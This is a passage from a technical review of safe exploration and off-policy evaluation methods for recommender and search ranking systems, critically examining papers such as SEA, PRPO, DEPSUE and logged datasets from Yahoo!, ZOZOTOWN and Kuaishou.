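The tests of SEA used labelled data sets converted into bandit problems. In the classification tests, each "user" is a text or, in one data set, a handwritten digit. The policy chooses a category and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The correct category is not revealed after a wrong choice. In a noisy version, correct choices receive a reward 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%. In the retrieval tests, a simulated searcher looks at results near the top more often than at lower ones, and clicks according to each document's relevance grade. In the noisiest version, the chance of a click ranges only from 40% for an irrelevant document to 60% for the most relevant. The retrieval tests use NDCG, which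 scores the ordering of the top ten results from 0 to 1.

The table shows the average gain per round over the baseline, after a million rounds of classification or ten million searches. The last column gives the results for one of the methods that learn without checking a policy before using it.

| Test | SEA | SEA without bounds | Unchecked method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean rewards | 0.338 | 0.342 | 0.353 (Thompson sampling) |
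| News texts (RCV1), noisy rewards | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.005 (epsilon-greedy) |
| Search (MSLR), clean clicks | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.118 (RankSVM) |
| Search (MSLR), noisiest clicks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.085 (RankSVM) |
| Search (Yahoo), noisiest clicks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 (RankSVM) |
| Search (Istella), noisiest clicks | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.014 (RankSVM) |

SEA never fell noticeably below the baseline, though methods without a safety check sometimes did. On the Istella data, RankSVM lost an average of 0.032 per search over the first 100,000 searches, and on the noisy news texts, epsilon-greedy was 1,362 rewards behind the baseline after 100,000 rounds. SEA avoided the loss on Istella because it kept the baseline throughout the noisiest search tests, but this also meant it missed a large improvement on the other two data sets.

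SEA without bounds deploys the copy as soon as its estimated reward is higher than the deployed policy's, with no margin for error. Jagerman and colleagues include it to represent the common industry practice of deploying a policy after a successful evaluation. It was as safe as SEA in every test and learned faster with clean feedback. The experiments therefore give no evidence that the confidence bounds prevented any bad deployments. They also don't compare SEA with another method that has a guarantee, because CLUCB was too slow for these data sets.

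### What SEA's proof leaves open

Jagerman and colleagues present SEA's safety theorem as a limit on bad deployments over the algorithm's whole run, but it covers only one round at a time. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability δ, which the experiments set to 5%, so the chance of error is up to 10% per round. Summed over a million rounds, that limit far exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict the chance of an error over the whole run.

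The simulation also makes SEA's reuse of its training data less of a problem than it would be on a feed. The digit data set has 7,291 training examples, so each one comes up about 137 times in a million rounds, and a policy that has memorised the answer earns the reward when the example comes up again. Memorised answers would help less on a feed, which keeps getting new users and new videos. But memorisation can't explain all of SEA's success, because its policies also matched or beat the baseline on test examples they had not trained on.

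According to the abstract, SEA never performs worse than the baseline "and, thus, does not harm the user experience". This follows only if the baseline's actions never carry any risk, which the paper states as an assumption, and if the reward captures the user's experience. The paper also assumes the latter in its test, where it treats a higher total reward as a better experience.

Jagerman and colleagues considered tracking risk with a separate signal, but objected that in search and recommendation any such signal is open to modelling bias and sometimes impossible to design.

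### Keeping a new ranking close to the old one

A search engine that shows five results from 100 documents can choose among about 9 billion rankings. Almost every ranking therefore has a propensity close to zero, which makes ordinary importance weights useless. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) instead uses each document's exposure, the probability that a user looks at it.

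Nobody logs where users look, so exposure has to come from a model of how people click. Gupta and colleagues assume that

chance of a click = chance of looking at that position × chance that the document is relevant.

In the simulation, users always look at the first result, look at the second a quarter of the time, the third a ninth, and so on down to the fifth. To correct for this, the method counts a click on a document that always appears third nine times as heavily as a click on one that always appears first.

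Their method then looks for the ranking policy with the highest

estimated clicks − √[(Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D].

N is the number of logged searches, and Z is the total exposure on a page, which is 1.46 in the simulation. D is the average squared ratio of new to old exposure, weighted by exposure under the old ranking, and equals 1 if exposure doesn't change. D is also the chi-squared divergence plus one, applied to exposure instead of to the choice of item. The table gives the deduction, in clicks per search, at a δ of 5%.

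| Change to a fixed ranking | D | After 400 searches | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.264 | 0.0053 |
| Fourth and fifth results swap places | 1.014 | 0.266 | 0.0053 |
| First and fifth results swap places | 17.4 | 1.10 | 0.022 |

No page in the simulation can earn more than 0.44 clicks on average, so after 400 searches the method can't move the fifth result to the top, whatever the log contains. It can swap results near the bottom, which carries almost no risk because few people look there. With a million searches, it can make the larger change too. The new ranker therefore copies the old one while data are scarce and can gradually depart from it as data accumulate.

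The paper proves that, for a given policy, the true expected number of clicks exceeds the penalised estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is weak when data are scarce. After 400 searches, the formula deducts at least 0.26 clicks, while the best and worst possible pages in the simulation differ by less than 0.15. Any protection at that point comes from copying the old ranker rather than from the bound. The theorem also applies to a policy fixed in advance, whereas the method uses the same clicks to search for the policy with the highest bound.

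In the experiments, the method protected performance. Gupta and colleagues trained a production ranker on 3% of the human relevance judgements in three public data sets, then generated clicks on its results. The table shows how many logged searches each method needed before its ranker was as good as the production ranker.

| Data set | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1,100 | 125 |
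| MSLR | 10,000 | 350 |
| Istella | 11,000 | 400 |

With a billion searches, the two methods reached nearly the same quality, so the penalty didn't hold back learning in the long run. However, the new ranker was worse than the old one for a short period, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to having to estimate the production ranker's behaviour from the log.

But the simulated users followed the click model that the theorem assumes, so the test couldn't reveal what happens when people browse differently. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, says that such guarantees fail if real behaviour diverges from the assumed model. The thesis calls a ranking policy safe if it performs better than the current production policy and unsafe if it performs worse.

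### When users click on the wrong results

A follow-up paper, *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), addresses the dependence on a click model. It first extends the penalty to doubly robust estimates and to users who trust the search engine and click on top results even when these are irrelevant. In the paper's simulation, an irrelevant document in first place gets a click 65% of the time. The extended method is still safe only if users' behavior matches the click model and the operator knows the model's parameters.

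Their second method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), does not have this requirement. A ranking metric gives each position a weight, so moving a document changes its weight. PRPO divides the document's new weight by its old one and stops counting any further benefit once this ratio leaves a permitted range. With a common metric and a range that ends at 1.15, if the old ranker put a promising document sixth, raising it above fourth adds no benefit. Similarly, lowering an unpromising document beyond a certain point adds no benefit. These limits depend only on the metric and the old ranking, so they hold however users click.

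Gupta and colleagues call PRPO's guarantee unconditional safety. They prove that for any permitted change in performance, however small, some range keeps the performance of the best PRPO ranking within that change. The proof sets both ends of the range to 1, which makes the best ranking identical to the old one and the difference in performance zero. It therefore shows only that performance won't deteriorate if the operator allows no changes to the ranking. It doesn't establish how much performance could be lost with a range that permits some learning.

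A range from 0.5 to 2 would limit the loss to half if every document kept at least half its old weight, but PRPO doesn't enforce this. Although it removes the incentive to push a document further down, the document can still fall when others rise past it.

To simulate the worst case, Gupta and colleagues reversed the click probabilities, so that simulated users mostly clicked on irrelevant documents. The penalised method became much worse as clicks accumulated, because its penalty shrinks with more data even when the data are misleading. PRPO with fixed ranges lost at most about 12% of the production ranker's performance on the Yahoo data, 10% on MSLR and 20% on Istella. When the range allowed no change, PRPO stayed at the production ranker's level after about 400 searches.

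With ordinary clicks, PRPO performed best when the range widened as data came in rather than staying fixed. After N searches the range ran from 100/N to N/100, so after 10,000 searches the ratio could be between 0.01 and 100, which is hardly a restriction. With that setting PRPO matched the production ranker after about 500 searches and eventually performed as well as the unprotected method. A fixed range limits improvement but keeps the protection, which a widening range eventually removes. An operator has to choose between them without knowing whether the clicks are misleading.

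The paper treats "adversarial" users as a threat to the ranker but doesn't consider how the ranker might harm users. It measures success by whether relevant documents come first, but for someone who searches for extreme diets, the most relevant page may be the most dangerous.

### Saving up reward to spend on new items

SEA and the ranking methods improve on a baseline that already covers the available items. Kiyohara and colleagues deal with items that the baseline has never shown. Their first method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), seeks the highest predicted reward, with a bonus for varied choices, subject to

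lower bound on the new policy's reward > C,

where C is 95% of the logging policy's reward. During training, a multiplier sets how strongly the policy copies logged choices that earned a reward. If the lower bound is below C, the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more like the old one. If the bound is above C, the multiplier falls. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that this process has a stable solution that meets the constraint, but their proof assumes that enough copying always pushes the bound above C.

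The lower bound assigns new items zero reward, so a policy that gives them a tenth of its slots must get at least 95% of the old reward from the other nine tenths. As a result, Safe OPG rarely shows new items when the logging policy is already good.

Their second method, called DEPSUE, spreads exploration over a few deployments and lets later ones use what earlier ones saved. For deployment k, the constraint is

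lower bound for policy k + average rewards of policies 1 to k − 1, added together > k × C.

In the imaginary feed, C is 38%, so the rewards from five deployments must add up to at least 190%. If the first four policies each average 40%, they contribute 160%, and the fifth policy needs a lower bound of only 30%. The conservative algorithms also let earlier rewards offset later losses, but here the losses can last for a whole deployment. Everyone who uses the feed during the fifth deployment could get a quarter fewer completed views than under the baseline.

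The constraint also gives every deployment the same weight. If the fifth served ten times as many people as each earlier one, the constraint would still hold even though the average over all users would be 32.9%, below the 38% floor. This couldn't happen in the experiments, where each deployment collected the same amount of data. The constraint also uses the average reward from each earlier deployment without a margin for chance variation.

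In the first test, Kiyohara and colleagues fitted a neural network to about a million film ratings from MovieLens and treated its predictions as the truth. They marked 800 films as familiar and 200 as new, and created seven logging policies of different quality. They ran each learning method 30 times per logging policy.

An unconstrained method that relied on its own reward predictions fell below the 95% floor in all 30 runs with each of the two best logging policies. A more cautious version, which lowers its predictions for uncertain films, fell below it in 17 and 19 of 30 runs with two of the poorer policies. Safe OPG never fell below the floor, but with the three best logging policies it earned only about 98% of the old reward, so it satisfied the constraint while making the service slightly worse. The constraint also limited improvement when the logging policy was poor. With the worst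 one, Safe OPG improved the reward by 3.7%, compared with 25.4% for DEPSUE with five deployments and 41.5% for the unconstrained method.

The paper's main text says that DEPSUE always satisfied the constraint in this test, but its appendix reports five violations in the setting with five deployments. These occurred with the three best logging policies, in one, three and one of 30 runs respectively. The violations were mild, since the lowest reward was 93.6% of the logging policy's, compared with 68.4% for the unconstrained method.

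Kiyohara and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary off-policy check before deployment would have caught the bad policies. They evaluated 210 policies from each unconstrained method on 50,000 separate impressions. The table shows how often each estimator made the wrong decision, first for the method that relied on its predictions and then for the cautious version.

| Estimator | Accepted a policy that was no improvement | Rejected a better policy |
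|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 100%, 100% | 0%, 4% |
| Doubly robust | 72%, 47% | 19%, 21% |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 10%, 32% | 78%, 42% |

The reward model overestimated the reward from new films, and this error carried over to the doubly robust estimator. Inverse propensity scoring, which assigns new films zero reward, ruled out many good policies along with the bad ones.

### Five percent at random

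The second test used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 labeled documents. For each document, the policy picks one of 10,000 labels, of which 2,000 are new. A correct label earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The logging policy follows a trained classifier but picks a familiar label at random in 80%, 50% or 20% of cases. Kiyohara and colleagues call these three versions of the policy poor, medium and near-optimal.

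The experiments also include a very simple competitor that follows the logging policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. The first three columns of figures are for the near-optimal logging policy.

| Method | Runs below the 95% floor | Reward relative to logging policy | Share of new items | Share of new items, poor logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30 of 30 | 56.3% | 13.1% | 16.7% |
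| Unconstrained, cautious predictions | 30 of 30 | 59.2% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| 5% at random | 0 of 30 | 97.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment (Safe OPG) | 0 of 30 | 103.8% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| DEPSUE, two deployments | 0 of 30 | 103.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 2 of 30 | 96.8% | 2.4% | 10.8% |

The paper says that DEPSUE satisfies the constraint "perfectly", but its table reports the two violations. These are within the error rate that Kiyohara and colleagues permit. DEPSUE's own rule averages over deployments, so a late policy can fall below 95% without breaking it. Still, 30 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. Two violations in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, and zero violations with a rate of up to about 10%.

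With the near-optimal logging policy, the simple rule does better than five deployments of DEPSUE on every measure in the table. It earns more reward, never breaks the constraint and shows twice as many new items. It also needs no log, confidence bound or training. Like the lottery in the imaginary feed, it always keeps at least 95% of the old policy's expected reward.

DEPSUE does better when the logging policy is poor. In that case, five deployments earned 3.2% more than the logging policy and 10.8% of choices were new items, while the simple rule earned 0.8% less. DEPSUE can find improvements among familiar items and use them to offset the losses from exploration, which a fixed share can't do. Whether this helps a real service depends on how much its current system can still be improved.

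Kiyohara and colleagues treat a larger share of new items as a benefit because it gives them a fair chance and produces data for later learning. For an operator worried about unrecorded harm, the same number measures how many people see something untested. The simple rule caps that number at 5%. DEPSUE has no such cap. It explores most when the reward on familiar items is easy to improve, regardless of how dangerous the new items are.

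### What a simulated user can lose

A simulated user is a formula that gives the probability of reward for each item. SEA's classification tests use texts in place of users, so a wrong label harms no one. Gupta and colleagues simulate searchers whose clicks depend on relevance grades, and the MovieLens experiments use a neural network's predicted ratings in place of viewers' responses. None of these simulations models memory of the last item, lost sleep or account closures, and the only outcome they record for a user is the reward that the experimenter defined.

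An experimenter could also add harm to the simulation. Suppose that new items in the Wiki10-31K test harmed one user in 200 and familiar ones one in 10,000, as in the imaginary feed. With the poor logging policy, five deployments of DEPSUE would cause about 6.3 harms per 10,000 choices, the simple rule about 3.5 and the cautious unconstrained method about 15. This order follows from the shares of new items and the two assumed rates, so it would reverse if the experimenter assumed that new items were safer than familiar ones.

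Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator was more informative about health because it modelled how a patient's glucose responds to each dose. A similar model for a feed would have to describe how an extreme dieting clip affects different viewers over the following month, and someone would first have to collect data on those effects from real people.

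## Evaluation checked against recorded logs of live services

Logs from live services record how real people responded, and a few of these logs allow a direct test of off-policy evaluation. An analyst uses the log from one group of users to estimate the reward a policy would produce, then compares the estimate with the reward the policy did produce in another group over the same days.

### Replaying the Yahoo! front page

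In May 2009, Yahoo! set aside a random share of visits to its front page and filled the main news slot with an article drawn at random from a pool. Human editors chose the pool and refreshed it every hour. Li and colleagues used the resulting log to test bandit algorithms by a method called replay, which treats recorded visits as if they were arriving live:

1. Take the next visit, and give the algorithm the user's features and the articles available at that moment.
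2. Let the algorithm pick an article.
3. If it picks the article that the user really saw, count the visit, note whether she clicked, and let the algorithm learn from her response.
4. Otherwise discard the visit and leave the algorithm unchanged.

The estimate is the click rate over the counted visits.

Random logging makes this estimate unbiased. If all K articles were equally likely to appear, the algorithm's pick matches the log with probability 1/K, whoever the user is and whatever the algorithm has learned so far, so the counted visits are a fair sample of all visits. If Yahoo! had shown a sports article mainly to young men, an algorithm that picked it for everyone would match mostly on young men, and the estimate would reflect their tastes. For a fixed policy, replay gives the same figure as self-normalised IPS, because every matching visit has the same weight. Replay can also test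 algorithms that learn as they go, because any sequence of counted visits is exactly as likely in replay as it is live, as Li and colleagues prove.

With about 20 articles in the pool, the method discards 95% of visits, so the main test week's 36 million visits leave about 1.8 million. Showing random articles also reduced clicks. Based on the replay estimate, the best algorithm would have received 1.8 times as many clicks as random choice did.

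### How replay compared with live results

A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), checked replay against live traffic. For ten days in November 2009, one group of users got the article with the highest estimated click rate, while another got random articles. The researchers replayed the first group's article choices on the second group's 40 million events. The resulting estimates were very close to the live click rates, both for individual articles and for each day overall.

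To get this agreement, Li and colleagues had to count consecutive views of an article as one, because users in the live group often saw the same leading article several times in a row. The repetition may have made them less likely to click. An operator who wanted to predict clicks per showing would probably have got too high an estimate.

Algorithms that learn were harder to check, because editors sometimes forced an article into the slot and the log did not record when they did. For each algorithm, Li and colleagues divided the replayed click rate by the live one and checked whether this ratio was the same for different algorithms on the same day. A line fitted to the daily ratios had a slope of 1.019 for two simple algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 for a simple algorithm and a personalised one over 18 days in 2010.

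Replay may not preserve the relative performance of algorithms as well as Li and colleagues conclude. If the fitted line passes near the origin, a slope of 1.113 means that replay's estimate of the two algorithms' relative click rates was off by about 11%. That error is about as large as the headline result of the first Yahoo! paper, a 12.5% gain in clicks from personalisation.

Random variation was a smaller problem. In 100 replays, each on a random half of about four million visits, the standard deviation of the click rate was between 1.1% and 2.4% of its average for the three algorithms tested. Other algorithms can be less stable. For example, one that commits to a single article after the first visit may do very well or very badly, and a longer log doesn't bring a single replay any closer to the algorithm's average performance.

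*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) raises a more serious objection. News articles stay active for a few hours to two days, and their click rates fall as they age. Since replay discards 19 visits in 20, an article active for a day gives the algorithm only 72 minutes' worth of traffic to learn from. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra days contain different articles. The paper suggests this is probably why an algorithm without personalisation won a public contest that used replay on Yahoo! data.

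The first Yahoo! paper contains evidence for this objection. The best personalised version of upper confidence bound earned 13% more clicks than the ordinary version when the algorithms could learn from all the counted visits, but the same version earned only 2% more when they could learn from 5% of those visits. Replay may therefore underestimate how well a personalised algorithm would do with full live traffic.

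The log recorded clicks, along with users' age, gender, location and past behaviour on Yahoo! sites. It contained no complaints and no measure of how an article affected anyone, so nobody could use it to estimate harm. The risk of harm was probably low because editors had chosen every article.

### Two policies in the same week

In November 2019, ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion store, ran two recommendation policies for seven days. One picked items uniformly at random and the other used Thompson sampling. A random draw decided which policy served each impression. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released both logs, with the propensities, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, so researchers can estimate each policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

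The experiment covered three campaigns, for all items, men's items and women's items, each with 34 to 80 items. About a tenth of the 26.7 million impressions showed randomly chosen items. In the all-items campaign, users clicked 0.35% of the time under random choice and 0.50% under Thompson sampling. Across the three campaigns, the store lost about 4,200 clicks by choosing items at random.

The table gives each estimator's typical error with 300,000 logged impressions, as a percentage of the policy's real click rate. The first three columns of figures are for estimating Thompson sampling's click rate from the random policy's log, and the last three are for estimating the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log.

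| Estimator | Thompson, all items | Thompson, men's | Thompson, women's | Random, all items | Random, men's | Random, women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 9% | 19% | 26% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Self-normalised IPS | 9% | 17% | 25% | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| Reward model alone | 30% | 26% | 9% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| Doubly robust | 10% | 17% | 24% | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Doubly robust, large weights reduced | 10% | 17% | 24% | 9% | 9% | 12% |

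If the store had run the new policy for 300,000 impressions, the measured click rate would typically have been off by 2% or 3%. The off-policy errors are several times larger. For all items, Thompson sampling's real click rate was 43% higher than that of random choice, so an estimate with a 10% error is accurate enough to show which policy is better. In the women's campaign, most of the estimators had errors about as large as Thompson sampling's advantage.

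No estimator was best throughout. The reward model alone was the worst choice in the all-items campaign but by far the best for estimating Thompson sampling in the women's campaign. Reducing large weights helped in one direction and made almost no difference in the other. An operator with a single log can't tell which of these cases applies to her. Saito and colleagues also tested an automatic procedure for choosing how much to reduce the weights, and in one case its error was about a third larger than the best setting's.

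Estimates from smaller logs can be useless. With 10,000 impressions, the IPS estimate of Thompson sampling's click rate in the women's campaign had a typical error of 0.68 percentage points, more than the click rate itself.

These conditions were favourable because both policies chose from the same items in the same week, which left no gaps in the support, and because Saito and colleagues could calculate the propensities from the policies' settings. They assumed that a click on one item doesn't depend on the other two displayed beside it, but they say this might not hold.

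The log contains clicks and coded user features such as age, gender and past clicks. Even if the store had also recorded a harm, its rate would have been hard to estimate. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 impressions is 50 times rarer than a click in the all-items campaign. If the errors come mainly from chance, the relative error would be about seven times larger for the harm, so a 10% error for clicks would correspond to about 70% for the harm.

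### Missing propensities and new candidates

Many logs don't include propensities. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms for Personalized News Recommendation* (Zhao, 2026) evaluates a policy on MIND, a large public log of news reading, and reconstructs the missing propensities by assuming that the site ranked articles by position. Most importance weights were near 1, and a few were above 2. IPS gave a slightly higher estimate than its self-normalised version, and the uncertainty interval for IPS was fairly narrow.

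Zhao takes these results as support for careful off-policy evaluation on news logs, but they can't show that the estimates are accurate. The interval comes from resampling the log, which reveals chance variation but not errors in the assumed propensities. There is also no live result for the policy Zhao tested.

Chapagain noted that a two-stage recommender can lose support when it gets a new candidate generator, even with exact propensities. Wang, Shi and colleagues at Amazon propose two remedies in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2025).

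The simpler remedy redistributes the new items' probability among the items on both the old and new shortlists. Suppose a new shortlist would give 80% of slots to familiar videos, which viewers complete 40% of the time, and 20% to new ones, which they complete 30% of the time. The true completion rate is 38%. IPS gives 32%, because it counts the new videos' completions as zero, and the remedy gives 40%. The remedy is more accurate here because the new videos' completion rate is closer to 40% than to zero. The second method sorts items into groups, each with at least one familiar member, and uses the familiar items' records for the new ones. A model of the reward can then correct for differences within a group.

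Wang and colleagues report less bias than standard methods on synthetic and benchmark data, with similar or lower variance. Neither remedy would be safe for estimating harm, because both assume that new items resemble old ones. If an extreme dieting clip were grouped with ordinary cooking videos, its estimated harm rate would be based on theirs.

### Random videos in a real feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, ran an experiment much like the one on the imaginary feed. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, it sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn uniformly from a set of 7,583, without telling users. Gao, Li and colleagues published the log in *KuaiRand* (2022). It contains 1,186,059 random showings and 322,278,385 ordinary ones, so random videos made up 0.37% of showings. Because the log also covers the two weeks before the experiment,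 the share during the experiment was about 0.7% if viewing was steady. Each user in the log saw about 43 random videos on average.

Although this is a large amount of exploration for research, the random set covers only about one in 4,200 of the 32 million different videos the users saw. A policy that chose one of the 7,583 random videos for each user would match the log only about 156 times. The log is therefore more useful for comparing broad types of video than for evaluating a policy that picks individual ones.

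Gao and colleagues' dataset also can't be used to check how accurate such an evaluation is, as ZOZOTOWN's two logs can, because they withheld the probability of inserting a random video to protect commercial secrets and give no propensities for the app's 15 ordinary recommendation policies.

Kuaishou recorded much more about its users than Yahoo! or ZOZOTOWN did. Its log has 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes, viewing time and "hate", which users choose to reject a video. Most of the videos shown at random also appeared as ordinary recommendations, about 1.4 million times in total. Researchers can therefore compare how often users reject the same videos when the app recommends them and when they are shown at random. Both groups have well over the 235,000 showings needed to detect a doubling of the rejection rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. For a single video with 156 random showings,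 however, even zero rejections would rule out only rates above about 2%.

The way Gao and colleagues selected users could hide some bad outcomes. They started with more than 200,000 people but kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos. Someone who left the app after an upsetting video in the first few days would probably not be in the data. They also filtered out advertisements and other spam beforehand, so the results might not apply to unfiltered uploads.

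Dislike is also different from harm, since the dieting viewer may well like the clip and follow its author. But KuaiRand includes user identifiers and times, which the public Yahoo! news logs and the Open Bandit Dataset lack for individual users. Because some videos were shown at random, a researcher could compare people who were randomly shown a dieting clip with people who were randomly shown something else, and see whether the first group watched more dieting videos over the following days, though the log does not record whether they also ate less.

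## Experiments that vary how much exploration users see

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, varied how much exploration people saw and compared their responses. More than 600 people took part, and each had to choose a film from a made-up streaming service.

Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes an experiment in which participants could save films to a shortlist and a panel recommended five more films based on that list. The experiment had six versions, with random films filling from none to all five of the slots. The researchers picked these films at random to measure the worst that exploration could do. Afterwards they asked participants how relevant, helpful and transparent the recommendations had been. They also recorded how often participants clicked on recommended films or added them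 to the shortlist.

One or two random films had no significant effect on the ratings and little effect on behaviour. With more random films, the ratings fell significantly and people interacted with the panel much less. Microsoft describes a fairly sharp threshold. Exploration beyond that threshold is also less useful to the operator, who can't learn without people's responses.

Two slots in five is 40%, eight times the share of exploration in the imaginary feed. However, participants saw all five films at once and could ignore the ones they disliked, which is harder when an app plays one video at a time. The finding of no significant effect is also weak. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller losses.

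### Where to put the random items

A large service can detect much smaller losses. Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, tested random titles on a streaming platform with over 100 million monthly users. They looked for a place on the homepage that many people reach but where little viewing happens, and chose a row that appeared in about 10% of sessions and accounted for about 1% of engagement. They named the row "Something Completely Different" and filled it with titles drawn at random from a pool of good-quality programmes.

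A second group got the same kind of titles mixed into the personalised "Recommended for You" row, in numbers also expected to take up about 1% of engagement. A control group got no random titles.

| Placement | Change in engagement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate row, low on the page | +0.28% | 0.062 |
| Mixed into the personalised row | −0.13% | 0.431 |

Neither result is significant, but the p-values imply fairly narrow 95% intervals, roughly 0 to +0.6% for the separate row and −0.5% to +0.2% for the mixed one. A loss of more than half a percent is therefore unlikely with either placement. The two placements may also differ, since the p-value for the 0.41-point gap between them would be about 0.01 if the groups were the same size.

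Chen and Hegde then used the data from the random row to make recommendations. If people who had watched programme A tended to enjoy B when it appeared at random, the system suggested B to other people who had watched A. This raised engagement by 0.94%, with a p-value below 0.001. The control group had no extra source of suggestions, so some of the gain may come from adding a source rather than from the randomness of its data. A control group with suggestions built the same way from ordinary viewing data would have separated these two effects.

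Placing the row far down the page also affects who takes part, since only people who scroll a long way see it. Chen and Hegde interpret this scrolling as a sign that users have lost interest in the top results and are open to something new, but some may just be having trouble finding anything to watch. The people who scroll this far see all the random titles, even though everyone benefits from the later improvement.

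### Rewarding a system for finding new interests

In these experiments, exploration makes the service worse for users at first and better later, because it produces better data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, argue that exploration can also benefit users directly, by helping them discover things that are new to them. They tested this at Google on a platform with billions of users. The system they changed picks several hundred candidates from 10 million items, and a separate ranking system then orders them.

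They tried three changes to the way the system learns:

1. **Entropy regularisation** adds α × H to the training objective, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). H is highest when every item is equally likely, so a larger α spreads recommendations more evenly.
2. **Intrinsic motivation** multiplies the reward by a constant, 4 in the live test, when a user enjoys an item from a topic that she has not engaged with in the past week. An item that she ignores has a reward of zero, so it earns no bonus however new its topic is.
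3. **Actionable representation** marks these discoveries in the user's history, which makes it easier for the system to follow them up.

Before the live tests, they scored each version on recorded data. Accuracy measures how well the top 50 recommendations match what users consumed. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. Novelty is higher when the items are less popular overall. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that the user enjoyed and came from a topic new to her. The last column gives the live-test result for the platform's main measure of user enjoyment.

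| Version | Accuracy | Diversity | Novelty | Serendipity | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 | – |
| Entropy regularisation, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 | slightly worse |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 | better |
| Intrinsic motivation and actionable representation | 0.063 | 0.859 | −10.20 | 0.046 | better than intrinsic motivation alone |

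All three versions made recommendations less accurate and more diverse, but only the two that raised serendipity improved the live result. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected both. Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity is what improves long-term experience, though they base this on a handful of live tests. In another test, they rewarded discoveries of new content providers instead of new topics. This raised provider serendipity by 11.5% offline but had no effect on the main live measure.

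The two successful versions also brought people back on more days. With both changes in place, more "casual" users (those active on one to four of the previous 14 days) became "core" users, the platform's most regular visitors. Chen and colleagues call these gains significant but don't give their size in the text. In the six-week test of intrinsic motivation, users engaged with a wider range of topics than the control group did, and the gap grew over time.

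These results provide little evidence about the danger of untested items. For the offline analysis, Chen and colleagues restricted the system to the 10 million most popular items of the past 48 hours, so even when a topic was new to a user, many other people had already seen the item.

### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

An ordinary A/B test has a flaw when exploration concerns new items. The operator randomly assigns users to two groups with different policies, but both groups share the same content. If exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the system can then recommend it to the other group too.

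Suppose half of the imaginary feed's users get 5% exploration and the other half get none. After a few weeks, the system has found enough good new videos to raise the ranking system's completion rate from 40% to 41% for everyone. But 5% of the exploring half's slots still go to unproven videos with a 30% completion rate, so that half averages 40.45%. The test shows a loss of 0.55 points from exploration, even though both halves now have higher completion rates than before the test.

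Google researchers developed a design called user-corpus co-diversion that prevents this leak. It divides the content as well as the users, and each group of users sees only its own share of the content. The system then can't use what it learns about a video in one group to help the other, so a comparison of the groups includes both the benefits and the drawbacks of exploration. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two shares have to match. A test that includes 10% of users should also include 10% of creators, which keeps the number of viewers per video the same as it would be after a full launch.

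According to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), this line of work has already established that users engage more when the system can draw on a larger pool of explored content. The paper comes from Pinterest, which considered this design but rejected it for three reasons. Dividing all content consistently across search and several kinds of recommendation would take too many resources. A test on a small share of the content can't show how users would respond to the full catalogue. The smaller catalogue also makes the service worse for users in the test, which limits how many tests can run at once.

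### What it costs to split the catalogue

Shen and colleagues measured that last problem at Snap by giving every group the same recommendation policy and varying only how much of the catalogue each group could see. The comparison group contained 10% of viewers, who could see content from 70% of creators. The table shows how much less the other groups engaged with new and little-known posts.

| Measure | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
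|---|---|---|
| Views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Completed stories | −19.0% | −41.8% |

People kept opening new posts but found fewer worth finishing. They watched slightly more of the established content instead, and the loss across the whole feed was about a tenth of the loss on new posts.

Shen and colleagues explain the loss with a model of the best post available to each viewer. Suppose the chance that a random post is worth more than x to her falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. The best of m posts is then worth about m^(1/α), apart from a constant, so if she keeps only a share p of the posts, the best one loses

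1 − p^(1/α)

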